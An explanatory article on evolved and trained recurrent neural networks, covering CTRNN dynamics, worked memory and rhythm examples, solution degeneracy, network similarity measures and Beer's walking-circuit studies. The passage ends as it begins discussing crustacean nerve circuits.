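# Same task, different mechanism: how separately evolved or trained networks differ inside

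## What is an evolved agent, and how is its network analysed?

An evolved agent is a simulated creature with a simple body, a few sensors, a few motors and a small neural network that links them. A computer program, rather than an engineer, sets the strengths of the network's connections by roughly imitating Darwinian evolution. It makes many random networks, tests each one in the body on a task, and breeds new networks from those that did well. When researchers repeat this from a different random start, they often get an agent that behaves much like the first but whose network works differently. How often this happens, and how deep the difference goes, matters to anyone who hopes to learn something general from analysing one such network.

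The method has been used to design robot controllers and to study cognition. Cliff, Harvey and Husbands, roboticists at the University of Sussex, argued in 1993 that designing controllers by hand would probably become prohibitively difficult as robots' interactions with their surroundings grew more complex, and they proposed evolving them automatically instead. Harvey, Di Paolo and colleagues (2005) describe evolved robots as a tool for studying minimal models of cognition with "minimal (or controllable) prejudices" about how the models should work inside.

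### Why build such simple agents?

Much of the scientific work goes back to Randall Beer, a cognitive scientist then at Case Western Reserve University. In 1996 he proposed that researchers evolve agents for what he called minimally cognitive behaviour. Brancazio, Segundo-Ortin and McGivern, in *Approaching Minimal Cognition*, quote his definition of it as "the simplest behavior that raises cognitively interesting issues". In the best-known of these tasks, the agent slides left and right along the floor while objects fall from above, and must catch the circles and avoid the diamonds. Other versions require it to remember where an object was once it is out of sight, or to deal with two objects at once. Beer (2002), in *Evolution and Analysis of Minimally Cognitive Model Agents*, admitted that "cognitive interest" is a somewhat subjective standard, and tied it to how sophisticated the behaviour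 is and how far it depends on something other than current sensory input.

He wanted models that could bring some evidence to arguments that had relied mostly on intuition. He was not trying to determine where cognition begins. *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana*, Fitzpatrick's MIT course paper re-creating the circle and diamond experiment, reports that the 1996 article closed with questions like these. Does the agent contain a circle detector and a diamond detector? Does it use representations in any meaningful sense? Or is the network only one part of a larger system, along with the body and the falling object, that produces the behaviour?

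Nobody could answer such questions for an animal, because its nervous system, body and environment could not be measured together in enough detail. Beer therefore called for "frictionless brains" in *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent*. These are idealised agents, named by analogy with the frictionless planes that let Galileo see that force is related to acceleration, not velocity. Beer accepted that such agents are unlikely ever to yield the specific quantitative predictions that realistic models can, and that many details of any one analysis reflect the modeller's choices of task, body and algorithm. He expected the benefits to be conceptual, in the form of worked examples and mathematical tools that might later be used on real nervous systems.

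### One evolutionary search from start to finish

*May We Have Your Attention*, by Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer, gives a clear example of how to evolve an agent. The agent has to catch two falling objects, one after the other. Each candidate agent is a list of numbers, the parameters of its network, and the search changes only these numbers. The body, the sensors and the pattern of connections between neurons stay the same.

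The program begins with 100 lists of random numbers between −1 and 1. It builds the network that each list describes, puts it in the simulated body and runs 30 trials. On each trial the agent earns 200 points minus its distance from each object when that object lands, and its average over the trials is its fitness. The program then ranks the 100 agents, copies the top two unchanged into the next generation and fills the other places with mutated copies of parents chosen at random, with better odds for higher ranks. Mutation shifts the whole list a random distance in a random direction, so every number changes a little. The new generation goes through the same trials, and the process repeats for 9,000 generations, or about 27 million simulated trials. Goldenberg and colleagues also made the test harder along the way. When the best agent passed a threshold, or when 600 generations had gone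 by without a change, they replaced that agent's best trial with a new one.

Many evolutionary algorithms also use crossover, which combines parts of two parents' lists into one child's list. Research on these agents often omits it. Goldenberg and colleagues used mutation alone, as did Fitzpatrick. Gallagher and Beer set the crossover rate to zero in *Evolution and Analysis of Dynamical Neural Networks for Agents*.

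A run is one complete search of this kind, from a fresh random population to the final generation. Chance affects the starting lists, the choice of parents and every mutation, so two runs with identical settings but different random seeds (the numbers that start the computer's random generator) follow different paths. Researchers repeat runs partly because some fail. Beer ran the circle and diamond search fourteen times, with different seeds and minor variations in the protocol, and seven runs produced agents that scored above 90%.

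Repeating evolutionary runs also helps separate what a network can do from what a search easily finds. Goldenberg and colleagues did 16 runs for each network size, varying the number of interneurons, the neurons between sensors and motors. The best agent with two interneurons performed as well as the best agents with eight, ten or twelve, but the average over the runs was lower for the small networks. Two interneurons are therefore enough for the task, but evolution has more trouble finding good networks of that size. One run per size could not have shown both results. Repeating runs was slow in the 1990s, when each of Gallagher and Beer's five runs on a walking task took about five days on a workstation.

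### Why selection leaves the mechanism open

Fitness depends only on where the agent ends up. In the circle and diamond task, the program measures the horizontal distance between agent and object when they reach the same height, rewards a small distance for circles and a large one for diamonds, and averages over 24 trials. The calculation does not include connection strengths or neuron activity, so two networks that bring the agent to the same places receive the same score, even if they do it differently.

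Selection acts only on the performance of the whole agent, so the experimenter commits to very little in advance about how the behaviour must come about. Beer counts this as a significant advantage of the method, because the search can turn up mechanisms that nobody had in mind. An experimenter who trained a network to contain a circle detector would simply find one. Every agent that Fitzpatrick evolved on Beer's specifications told the shapes apart by some measure of their width, whereas Beer had speculated about smooth and pointed outlines.

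The experimenter limits which mechanisms evolution can find. Beer's agent has seven sensory neurons, five interneurons and two motor neurons, and its left half must mirror its right, so evolution can find only mechanisms that fit this wiring and body. The choice of trials also matters, because rare situations barely affect average fitness. The best agent that Goldenberg and colleagues evolved had a fitness of 97%, but in about one in a thousand trials, one object overtakes the other out of the agent's sight, and the agent caught both objects in only 20% of those trials.

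### The network and its equation

Nearly all of this work uses the continuous-time recurrent neural network, or CTRNN. "Recurrent" means that signals can travel in loops, so that a neuron's output may come back to affect it later. "Continuous-time" means that activity changes smoothly, without the layer-by-layer steps of most artificial networks. Each neuron i obeys the equation

τᵢ · dyᵢ/dt = −yᵢ + Σⱼ wⱼᵢ σ(yⱼ + θⱼ) + Iᵢ

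The state of neuron i is yᵢ, a single number that changes at the rate dyᵢ/dt. A neuron with a larger time constant τᵢ responds more slowly, so its past affects it for longer. The term −yᵢ is a leak, which alone would return the state to zero. The sum adds up the signals from all neurons j, including neuron i itself. Neuron j has the output σ(yⱼ + θⱼ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The bias θⱼ sets the state at which the output is 0.5. The weight wⱼᵢ is the strength of the connection from j to i, positive if it excites and negative if it inhibits. In most of these agents, only sensory neurons receive outside input, Iᵢ. Some versions also multiply the term inside σ by a gain, which makes the response steeper. Evolution sets the weights, biases and time constants, and the gains where they vary. In Gallagher and Beer's 22-neuron walking network, it had to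 set 94 parameters.

Beer (2021), in *The Global Structure of Codimension-2 Local Bifurcations in Continuous-Time Recurrent Neural Networks*, calls the CTRNN arguably the simplest continuous-time model that captures the nonlinear dynamics and recurrent connections of nervous systems. Neuroscientists most often use it to model the average firing rates of nerve cells, where the output σ(y + θ), not the state y, corresponds to the rate. Mathematicians have proved that a large enough CTRNN can approximate any smooth dynamics, so the form of the equation alone rules out very few behaviours.

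### Attractors, basins and bifurcations

To understand such a network, an analyst holds the input constant and works out where the state goes from each possible starting point. The resulting map is called the phase portrait. A simple example is a single neuron that excites itself, with a self-weight of 8, a bias of −4, a time constant of 1 and an input of zero. Its state y stops changing when y = 8σ(y − 4), which holds at about 0.17, exactly 4 and about 7.83. From any start below 4 the state settles at about 0.17, and from any start above 4 it settles at about 7.83. These two values are attractors, and the ranges of starting points that lead to them are their basins. The state would also stay at exactly 4, but the slightest disturbance would send it toward one of the attractors.

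If we add a second neuron that receives signals from the first and sends none back, we can draw the two states as the axes of a map, with the first neuron's state running from left to right. The attractors become two points, one on the left and one on the right. Between them is a saddle point, which the state approaches from above and below but leaves to the left and right. The name comes from the way a marble on a saddle rolls towards the middle along the horse's back and falls off at the sides. The vertical line through the saddle point is the border between the two basins.

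Now suppose the first neuron's input slowly rises. The left-hand attractor and the saddle move towards each other, and at an input of about 1.07 they meet and vanish. The state then moves to the right-hand attractor, the only one left, wherever it was before. A qualitative change like this, which happens as some quantity passes a critical value, is called a bifurcation. If a pair of resting points merges or appears, it is a saddle-node bifurcation. When the input falls back to zero, the left-hand attractor returns, but the state stays on the right unless the input drops below about −1.07. This dependence on past input is the simplest form of memory in these networks. The other common kind of bifurcation is the Hopf bifurcation, in which a resting point changes its stability and a cycle appears or disappears around it. Networks that have to produce a rhythm, such as the swing of a leg, can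 use a cycle as their attractor.

An agent's sensor input keeps changing as it moves. Analysts usually treat the sensor signals as slowly changing parameters of the network and draw a separate phase portrait for each value. *Neurodynamics in the Sensorimotor Loop* states that this method assumes the signals change slowly enough for the network always to settle on an attractor. When the neurons are slow and the object falls fast, a portrait still shows which way the state is moving, but the state may never reach the attractor.

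The walking agent of Gallagher and Beer shows why the analysis should include the body. It has one leg, which swings back and forth while the agent waits for an object. Gallagher and Beer removed neurons from the network one after another and traced the swing to two motor neurons and the sensors that register the leg's angle. Over a certain range of leg angles, this pair of neurons has two attractors. As the leg moves, the sensor signal changes and drives the pair through that range to the other attractor, and the leg turns back. Because the network and leg produce the rhythm together, "mechanism", for these agents, means the way the network's changing state produces the behaviour in combination with the body and surroundings.

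### Which agents get the analysis

Such work is slow, and a complete mathematical analysis is available only for tiny circuits. *The Complexity of Dynamics in Small Neural Circuits* credits Beer's earlier work with a fairly complete account of the bifurcations of one and two neurons, and Beer's 2021 paper works through examples of up to four. Larger networks require computer simulation and experiments on the agent. Fitzpatrick studied an agent with five interneurons that all influenced one another. The activity of every one correlated with the object's width, so the correlations did little to show which neurons mattered. He made progress by switching the object's shape in mid-fall, showing a single sensor the opposite shape from the rest, and giving individual neurons a brief "kick" at different times to see when the agent's final choice would flip.

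Because this analysis takes so much work, researchers usually do several runs, analyse the best agent of the best run in depth, and report the others only as scores or in a few sentences. Beer's long study of circles and diamonds examines one agent out of fourteen runs at three levels: the whole system of agent and environment, the interaction between the two, and the properties of the neurons. He defended the choice as a first step, arguing that nobody can draw general principles from many agents without being able to analyse one.

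However, which agent is best depends on the trials used to test them. Gallagher and Beer's top three walkers had errors of 1.40, 1.65 and 12.73 on the six starting positions used during evolution. On 2,000 random positions, their errors were 9.19, 33.42 and 6.87, so the third agent did best. The top scorer is also, by definition, an unusual product of the search, and its score does not show whether its mechanism is common.

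Gallagher and Beer also described the best agents from their other four runs in one paragraph. They reported that all four worked qualitatively like the one they had analysed, with interneurons switching a swinging leg into a stepping mode. But which sensors responded to the object, and how the interneurons made the switch, "vary greatly from agent to agent".

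## When do two networks solve the same task differently?

Gallagher and Beer's walkers worked the same way when described coarsely but differently when described in detail. Both descriptions are correct, so whether two networks solve a task differently depends on what we choose to compare.

### Levels of comparison

The most detailed way to compare two networks is by their parameters, the exact weights, biases and time constants. A coarser comparison uses only the wiring, meaning which neurons connect to which and whether each connection excites or inhibits. Analysts can also compare activity, the states the neurons pass through during the task, or the phase portrait, with its attractors and basins for each fixed input. More abstractly, they can describe the portrait as a few discrete states and the inputs that move the network between them. Behaviour under test is what the agent does in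 situations the search did not include, such as a longer delay, added noise or the loss of a neuron. Fitness is the agent's score during the search.

Two agents with the same fitness may differ at every other level, whereas agents with the same parameters, body and surroundings match at all levels.

Turner, Dabholkar and Barak (2021), in *Charting and Navigating the Space of Solutions for Recurrent Neural Networks*, used Aristotle's four causes to clarify what a "solution" is. A trained network has an architecture, dynamics, a training process that produced it and a task that it performs. They compared networks only on neural activity during the task and responses to unexpected inputs, both of which an experimenter could also measure in an animal.

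Some differences between networks are trivial. The order in which a program lists the neurons has no effect on what the network does, but five interneurons can be listed in 120 orders, each with a different table of weights. *Layers at Similar Depths Generate Similar Activations Across LLM Architectures* (2025) mentions reordered axes and flipped signs as differences of this kind, and treats deciding which properties to regard as arbitrary as the hard part of any comparison. An example with very small networks shows that this decision is harder than renumbering makes it look.

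### Three ways to remember one bit

Suppose a network has to remember whether it received a pulse of input. After a delay, its output should be above 0.5 if the pulse came and below 0.5 if it did not. At least three small CTRNNs can do this.

A self-exciting neuron, like the earlier one with a self-weight of 8, can do this alone. Here the self-weight is 6, the bias is −3 and the time constant is 1, so its state y is at equilibrium where y = 6σ(y − 3). The two attractors are at about 0.42 and 5.58, with outputs of about 0.07 and 0.93. The neuron starts at the lower attractor, and a pulse that pushes its state past 3 moves it permanently to the upper one.

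An inhibitory pair consists of two neurons with biases of +3 that inhibit each other with weights of −6 and have no self-connections. When one output is high it holds the other down, and the low output of the other leaves the first free to stay high. At rest the two outputs satisfy

o₁ = σ(3 − 6o₂) and o₂ = σ(3 − 6o₁).

Because 1 − σ(x) = σ(−x), these equations hold whenever o₂ = 1 − o₁ and o₁ = σ(6o₁ − 3). The second condition is also the equation for the self-exciting neuron's output, so the pair has the same two stable values. The pair stores a pulse as (0.93, 0.07) and no pulse as (0.07, 0.93), and the experimenter reads the first neuron.

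A slow neuron has no recurrent connections. Its time constant is 100 and its bias is −5, and the pulse raises its state from 0 to 10. The state then decays as 10·e^(−t/100). After 20 time units, 82% of it remains and the output is 0.96. After 200, 14% remains and the output is 0.03, close to the 0.007 of a neuron that received no pulse.

If every trial has a delay of 20, all three networks are correct on every trial, so an evolutionary search would give them the same fitness. The slow neuron starts to fail at a delay of about 69, when its state falls to 5, and at a delay of 200 it always outputs "no pulse". The other two networks hold the bit for as long as nothing disturbs them.

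Lesions distinguish the self-exciting neuron from the inhibitory pair, whereas a longer delay does not. Adding an unconnected neighbour to the self-exciting neuron gives both networks two neurons, so the same lesion can be applied to each. Removing the second neuron then has no effect on the self-exciting one. In the pair, it removes the first neuron's only input, so that neuron's state goes to 0 and its output goes to σ(3), about 0.95, whichever bit it was storing. Cutting all self-connections instead destroys the self-exciting neuron's memory but does not affect the pair, which has no self-connections.

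| Level | Self-exciting neuron and inhibitory pair | Self-exciting neuron and slow neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Different | Different |
| Wiring | Self-excitation; mutual inhibition | Self-excitation; no recurrence |
| Activity | Same in the neuron that stores the answer, different in its neighbour | Constant; decaying |
| Phase portrait | Two attractors and a saddle in both | Two attractors; one attractor |
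| Abstract organisation | Two lasting states in both | Two lasting states; one state that expires |
| Behaviour under test | Same at long delays, different after a lesion | Different at long delays |
| Fitness (delay of 20) | Same | Same |

### When can a single neuron hold a bit?

The self-weight of 6 is no accident. A single neuron can have two attractors only if its self-weight exceeds 4, and the reason takes a few lines. For a neuron with a time constant of 1, write the rate of change as

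f(y) = −y + wσ(y + θ) + I.

The neuron rests where f(y) = 0. If it has two attractors, f must be negative just above the lower one and positive just below the upper one, because the state returns to an attractor after a small disturbance. So f must rise somewhere between them. The slope of f is −1 + wσ′(y + θ), and σ′ = σ(1 − σ) peaks at 1/4 when the output is 0.5. The slope can therefore be positive only if w/4 > 1, that is, if w > 4. With a smaller self-weight, f falls everywhere and crosses zero once, so the neuron has a single attractor. The time constant affects the neuron's speed but not its resting points. In versions of the equation with a gain g, the condition becomes gw > 4.

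A neuron with a self-weight above 4 has a memory only if the sum of its bias and input also lies within a certain window. For a self-weight of 6, the window runs from about −3.42 to −2.58. The self-exciting neuron's bias of −3 is in the middle of this window, so a steady input of more than about 0.42 in either direction removes one of its two attractors. With a bias of 0, it would have only one attractor, near an output of 1.

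Neither neuron of the inhibitory pair has a self-weight, so the two can hold a bit only through the loop between them. A small change in one neuron passes through two weights and two activation slopes of at most 1/4 before it returns, so the product of the weights, which is 36 here, must exceed 16 for the loop to hold a bit.

### Do trained networks find such alternatives?

An experimenter chose the weights of these three memories by hand, but gradient descent, which adjusts weights step by step to reduce error, arrives at similar alternatives. Turner and colleagues trained 10,000 randomly initialised two-neuron networks to start at one point and reach another at time 10. In one solution they show, the state settles at an attractor near the target. In another, it circles on a limit cycle, a closed loop that passes near the target. In a third, it passes through the target and then decays to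 zero. The loss depends only on the position at time 10, so it does not distinguish between these solutions, although the three networks would later be in quite different places.

Networks trained on memory tasks differ in much the same way as the self-exciting and slow neurons. *Slow manifolds in recurrent networks encode working memory efficiently and robustly* (2021) finds four mechanisms in trained networks: separate fixed points for memory and response, slow decay towards a single fixed point, a limit cycle, and a mixture of fixed point and cycle. Noise disrupts them differently. It can push a network with separate fixed points into the wrong basin, whereas it pushes a slowly decaying network off the path that encodes the right answer.

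Qian and Pehlevan (2026), in *Efficiency and robustness partition the solution space for memory in recurrent networks*, compared the best solutions under different penalties for a network that has to reproduce a number after a delay. With a penalty on connection weights, the best network holds the number in one persistent pattern of activity. With a penalty on activity, the best networks pass the number along a chain of patterns and amplify it just in time for recall. Chain-like networks need little activity during the delay, but they were the most sensitive to noise.

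Ordinary training also misses some solutions. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) introduces a method that penalizes each new network if a linear function of earlier networks' activity predicts its own. The resulting networks held information in patterns that changed throughout the delay, with none in fixed points or slow manifolds, and sometimes did better than the usual solutions under conditions outside their training. When all runs reach the same solution, that agreement may therefore reflect biases in the training method as much as what the task requires.

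### Degeneracy

Biologists use the word degeneracy for cases where different structures yield the same function. It differs from redundancy, where spare copies of one structure do the same job. *Multiple mechanisms of rhythm switching in recurrent neural networks* (2026) takes the term from work on biological circuits by Edelman and Gally and by Marder and Taylor, and applies it to trained networks that produce the same input-output relation through different internal structures. Whether two structures are degenerate depends on the function being considered. The slow neuron and the self-exciting neuron both work for a delay of 20, but only the self-exciting neuron works for a delay of 200.

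Huang, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Controlling Solution Degeneracy across Task-Trained Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured degeneracy among independently trained networks in three ways: the distance between their weights, the distance between their dynamics, and the spread of their errors on inputs outside training. *Degeneracy along the sensorimotor hierarchy* (2026) objects that the first two show only how widely the solutions scatter. It argues that to find out whether differences in weights or dynamics matter, the networks should be tested under a condition they were not optimised for. The objection has force, because networks with widely scattered weights can implement what is in effect the same mechanism.

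Some differences do not show up even in a demanding test of behaviour. Ger and Barak (2026), in *Learning Reveals Invisible Structure in Low-Rank RNNs*, constructed two networks with different connections but identical activity and output, even when the input was noisy. When they trained both on the same task, the networks learned along different paths, and only one got stuck on a plateau for a while. Whether such networks count as the same depends on whether the analyst cares only about what they compute now or also about how further training would change them.

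### Measures of sameness and what each ignores

Weight distance is the most direct measure. Huang and colleagues tried to remove the effect of neuron order by searching for the renumbering that brings two weight tables closest together, then took the square root of the summed squared differences. Swapping the numbers of the self-exciting neuron and its idle neighbour gives a raw distance of 8.5 between two otherwise identical networks, and renumbering reduces it to 0. The distance to the inhibitory pair is 10.4 under either numbering.

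Renumbering neurons does not correct for flipped signs. If the second neuron of the inhibitory pair is flipped, so that its output is high whenever it used to be low, the first neuron will behave exactly as before as long as both weights change from −6 to +6, both biases change from +3 to −3, and any outside input to the second neuron changes sign. The neurons then excite each other instead of inhibiting each other. The distance between the original and flipped pairs is 17.0, far more than the distance between the original pair and the self-exciting neuron, which works by a different circuit. But the flip is not wholly trivial, because silencing the second neuron leaves the inhibitory version stuck at 1 and the excitatory version stuck at 0.

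Fixed-point topology compares two phase portraits by how many resting points they have, which of these are stable and how they connect. By this measure, the pair, its mirror image and the self-exciting neuron with its neighbour are all the same. It doesn't measure speed. A slow neuron with a time constant of a million would pass every delay test an experimenter has time to run, but it would still have only one attractor. Networks with different kinds of long-run behaviour can therefore behave alike over the short periods a task covers.

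Representational similarity measures test whether two networks arrange their responses to the same inputs in the same way. Centred kernel alignment (CKA) builds a table of similarities between every pair of inputs for each network, then measures how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. Procrustes analysis rotates one network's cloud of responses to fit the other's as closely as possible and reports the remaining mismatch. Reordering a network's neurons or rotating its activity does not change either result. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, point out the drawback that the result then depends entirely on which inputs the analyst chose.

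For the one-bit memories, CKA depends on when the states are recorded. Linear CKA, the common version, was computed between the self-exciting neuron and the slow neuron from states recorded with and without a pulse, after the self-exciting neuron had settled. It is 0.99 at delays of 0, 10 and 20 but 0.48 at delays of 0, 100 and 200, although the networks are the same. Between the self-exciting neuron and the inhibitory pair, CKA is 1 for either set of delays, so it does not detect the difference that a lesion reveals.

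CKA also gives most weight to the directions in which activity varies most. In the activity-saving networks of Qian and Pehlevan, the patterns that varied most were not the ones that most influenced the output. A high CKA score could therefore come mostly from activity that has little effect on the output.

Ostrow, Eisen and colleagues (2023) introduced dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) in *Beyond Geometry*. It compares how two networks' activity changes over time rather than the positions that activity occupies. For each network, the analyst records activity over time and combines each moment's activity with that of several earlier moments into one longer list of numbers. The analyst then fits a matrix that predicts the next list from the current one. The DSA distance is the mismatch that remains between the two networks' matrices after the best rotation or reflection.

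Dynamical similarity analysis (DSA) did well in cases where the answer was known. Ostrow and colleagues trained 240 networks to remember the last pulse on each of three channels, varying architecture, activation function, learning rate and random seed. All the networks had eight stable points arranged like the corners of a cube. Procrustes analysis grouped them by architecture, whereas DSA gave distances close to zero. The reverse test used three kinds of network, one with two attractors, one with a line of resting points and one with a single attractor. Their inputs made their average activity indistinguishable. Procrustes could not separate the kinds, but a classifier using DSA distances did so almost perfectly. Noise helped in this test because it pushed the networks away from their attractors, which made it possible to observe how they returned.

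Transfer entropy, a measure of influence between parts, is the amount by which one neuron's past improves the prediction of another neuron's next value beyond what the second neuron's own past allows. Comparing it across two networks can show whether information flows along the same routes. It requires activity that varies, so it is zero for the inhibitory pair at rest without noise, even though the connections between its neurons keep the bit in place. With a little noise it becomes positive, but it takes the same value for the pair and for its mirror image, so it does not distinguish excitation from inhibition. A third neuron that drives two others at different lags can also produce transfer entropy between them even if they are not connected.

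### When the measures disagree

*Beyond DSA* (Godara, Tay and Mattar, 2026) criticises DSA directly, starting from a strict definition of sameness called conjugacy. Two systems are conjugate if some relabelling h matches every state of one with a state of the other, and running a step then relabelling gives the same result as relabelling then running a step. In symbols, h(f(x)) = g(h(x)) for every state x, where f and g are the rules that move the two systems forward. The inhibitory pair and its mirror image fit this definition exactly, with the flip as the relabelling.

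DSA is meant to detect conjugacy, but it searches only over rotations and reflections of the fitted matrices. Godara and colleagues show that it can go wrong in both directions. Conjugate systems can look far apart because some relabellings are not rotations, and systems that no relabelling connects can look close because a rotation matches their fitted matrices.

They then tested an alternative that considers only alignments that some relabelling could produce. They took ten versions of a simple one-variable equation, ranging from one with a single resting point to a chaotic one, and made an exact conjugate copy of each by stretching its coordinate. Their method recognised the copies and DSA did not. However, they had given their method a family of relabellings that contained the correct one, and no such family is available for a network whose mechanism is unknown. Plain DSA also ignores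 the input, so two similar networks can look different because their inputs differ. An extension called *InputDSA* addresses this problem, which matters a good deal for evolved agents because their own movements shape what they sense.

When comparing representations, the choice of inputs can matter more than the choice of similarity measure. Khaous and Wisniewski compared 27 representations of speech with the known acoustic arrangement of vowels in 15 languages. They were studying the advantage of pre-trained models over simple acoustic features, which was 0.0545 in similarity score. Changing which vowel categories were compared, but not how many, moved the gap between two representations by 0.146 on average. In contrast, the gap had the same sign and a similar size under three similarity measures, and the ranking of models held when the vowels changed. *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness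 and Universality* (2025) also found that, on a fixed dataset, the choice of measure had no major influence on the similarity estimates.

CKA can still indicate similarity where there is none, depending on the ratio of neurons to inputs, as *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) notes. Khaous and Wisniewski also cite earlier work in which researchers set CKA to arbitrary values without substantially changing what a network computed.

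Measures disagree most when they compare networks at different levels. When Huang and colleagues made tasks harder, separately trained networks became more alike in dynamics but less alike in weights, and a measure of representational similarity did not follow the same pattern as DSA. A claim that separate runs "converge" or "diverge" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the level, measure and inputs.

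No available measure removes the need for those choices. *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026) reports three criteria from earlier work: a measure should not depend on a particular dataset, should ignore trivial symmetries such as neuron order, and should be practical for large networks. Comparing behaviour fails the first criterion because two networks that agree on the tested inputs may disagree elsewhere. One measure that uses only the weights meets all three, but only for a special class of architectures that excludes the standard transformer.

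## How alike are walking circuits evolved in separate runs?

The first systematic comparison of separately evolved networks was of walking circuits. In *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, Beer, Chiel and Gallagher (1999) evolved three populations of circuits, one each with three, four and five neurons, and analysed the ten best of each size. Each member of a population is the final result of its own run, not one of the candidates within a single search. A CPG, or central pattern generator, is a circuit that produces a rhythm without rhythmic input. Animals have such circuits for walking, swimming and feeding.

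Each circuit drives one simulated leg. One motor neuron lifts and lowers the foot and two others swing the leg forwards and backwards, so the four-neuron circuits also have one interneuron and the five-neuron circuits have two. Fitness depends on the body's average forward speed.

### Dynamical modules

A circuit of five neurons that all influence one another is hard to analyse because its state moves in five dimensions. Beer and colleagues simplified the problem by using the fact that the neurons seldom all change at once. Most outputs stay nearly steady for a while, and then one neuron or a small group switches to another nearly stable set of outputs while the other neurons' outputs stay almost constant. The neurons that switch together form a dynamical module. During the switch, an analyst can treat the other neurons as fixed inputs, which reduces the five-neuron problem to a one- or two-neuron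 problem they can study with a phase portrait.

Two neurons, A and B, are enough to show how modules make a rhythm. Both are copies of the earlier self-exciting neuron, with a self-weight of 6 and a time constant of 1. Each can hold a bit only while its bias plus input stays between about −3.42 and −2.58. Above that range it settles at a high output, and below it at a low one. A has a bias of −2 and excites B with a weight of 2, while B has a bias of −4 and inhibits A with a weight of −2. If a high output is about 0.9 and a low one about 0.1, the circuit goes through four steps.

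| Outputs at the start | Neuron pushed out of its window | Its bias plus input | What happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| A high, B low | B | −4 + 2 × 0.9 = −2.2 | B switches to high |
| A high, B high | A | −2 − 2 × 0.9 = −3.8 | A switches to low |
| A low, B high | B | −4 + 2 × 0.1 = −3.8 | B switches to low |
| A low, B low | A | −2 − 2 × 0.1 = −2.2 | A switches to high |

The last step restores the outputs of the first, so the cycle repeats about every 22 time units. Neither neuron would produce a rhythm if the other's output were constant. While B's output climbs from 0.1 to 0.9, A's stays between 0.9 and 0.96, steady enough to treat as constant. Each neuron is therefore a separate module, and when one switches, it removes the attractor where the other had settled.

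### Six general principles

Beer and colleagues drew six principles from their evolved circuits:

1. Circuits with more interneurons walked better.
2. The ten best circuits of each size could all be divided into dynamical modules.
3. The modules were multistable, meaning that the same module could rest in several output configurations and switch between them.
4. The rhythm was a closed chain in which one module destabilised the next, until the last destabilised the first. The researchers also enumerated the modular structures that are possible.
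5. Modules of a single neuron were common, and some had an identifiable job.
6. In many circuits the division into modules changed during the cycle, so that the same neuron could belong to different modules at different moments.

The principle about closed chains is partly true by necessity, because a rhythm has to return to where it began. Any rhythmic circuit whose neurons switch on and off therefore passes through some closed sequence. The real finding is that the switches are far enough apart in time for an analyst to treat the rest of the circuit as fixed during each one.

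The principle also doesn't imply that all thirty circuits went through the same chain, because two circuits can both be closed chains of modules and still pass through their states in quite different orders. If three neurons each switch on once and off once per cycle, and no two switch at the same time, the six switches can follow one another in 120 different orders. For five neurons, the number is 362,880. The researchers drew these principles from the best circuits, so the principles may not hold for mediocre ones.

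According to enfascination's reading notes on *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking*, Beer and colleagues required a general principle to be a recurring pattern, visible at a particular scale, with a quantitative theory that could explain and predict. The module description yields such predictions, including how long each phase of the rhythm lasts and what a change of parameters will do. In the two-neuron circuit, for example, if A's bias rises from −2 to −1.4, its bias plus input with B fully on is about −3.3, which is inside the window. A then keeps its high attractor, so the second step never happens and the rhythm stops with both neurons on.

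### Why the circuits differ while the principles hold

The thirty circuits varied widely in their connections and parameters. enfascination reports that Beer and colleagues could find general principles only at a fairly abstract level, and saw almost only variability below it. They attributed this to degeneracy, meaning that many different structures can produce the same function, at three successive stages.

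First, many sets of parameters give the same dynamics. In the two-neuron circuit, A's bias can take any value from −2.4 to −1.6 without changing the order of the four steps. Changing several parameters at once can leave a circuit's dynamics nearly unchanged, even when each change alone would disturb them.

Second, many patterns of neural activity can produce the same movement, depending on the body. For example, when a leg is already at the limit of its swing, a motor neuron that keeps pushing it has no further effect on its position. Two circuits can therefore differ in their neural activity but move the leg in the same way, so Beer and colleagues had to analyse the mechanics of the model body before they could relate neural activity to behaviour.

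Third, many movements give the same fitness because the leg can reach the same average speed in different ways. The researchers compared the evolved circuits with an optimal controller for the same leg. They needed this benchmark to judge which variations in the motor pattern mattered.

Together, the three stages explain how separate runs can produce such different circuits with similar scores, but they do not predict how different the circuits will be. Even if a wide range of parameters would work, evolution may keep finding ones in a small part of that range, so only repeated runs can show how much the circuits vary.

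Beer and colleagues also warned that a dynamical module, a group of neurons that switch together, need not do a single job such as lifting the foot. They concluded that, without other constraints, there is no compelling reason to expect circuits to divide into functional parts as the number of interneurons grows. So even if a neuron has a clear job in one three-neuron circuit, a larger circuit from another run may not have a counterpart.

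### Which wirings can walk?

The evolved circuits differed in their connections, but the CTRNN equation implies that some wirings can't produce a rhythm. If signals travel only one way through a circuit, with no loop apart from self-connections, the first neuron receives nothing from the others, so its state can only move in one direction until it settles. The second neuron then has a constant input and settles too, and so on down the line. A rhythm therefore requires a loop through at least two neurons.

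A two-neuron circuit can oscillate only if one neuron excites the other and is inhibited in return. If both connections are excitatory, neither state can turn back once both are rising or both are falling, because each keeps pushing the other in the same direction, so the pair must eventually settle. If both connections are inhibitory, flipping the sign of one neuron turns the circuit into the excitatory case, as with the inhibitory pair that stores a bit, so it must settle too.

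Larger circuits can be wired in many more ways. Counting only connections between different neurons, there are 64 possible wirings for three neurons, 4,096 for four and more than a million for five. Psujek, Ames and Beer studied how wiring and dynamics interact in pattern generators evolved for the same kind of task in *Connection and coordination* (2006). According to enfascination's notes on the paper, they covered all wirings of up to four neurons and a representative sample of those with five.

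The fitness of these circuits formed three plateaus. Circuits on the lowest could take a single step, those on the middle one took coordinated steps, and those on the highest took well-coordinated steps. Psujek and colleagues worked out necessary and sufficient conditions for reaching each plateau, and found that some wirings evolve more readily than others. Circuits with the same wiring could still differ widely in their dynamics. It is therefore possible to tell from a wiring diagram that a circuit is unable to walk well, but not how a walking circuit produces its rhythm.

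### Do animals' circuits vary as much?

Evolved circuits are idealised, and an animal's nervous system might be under much tighter control. The best place to check is the stomatogastric ganglion of crabs and lobsters, a small cluster of nerve cells that drives stomach movements. Researchers can recognise the same cell types in every animal, so they can compare each type across animals.

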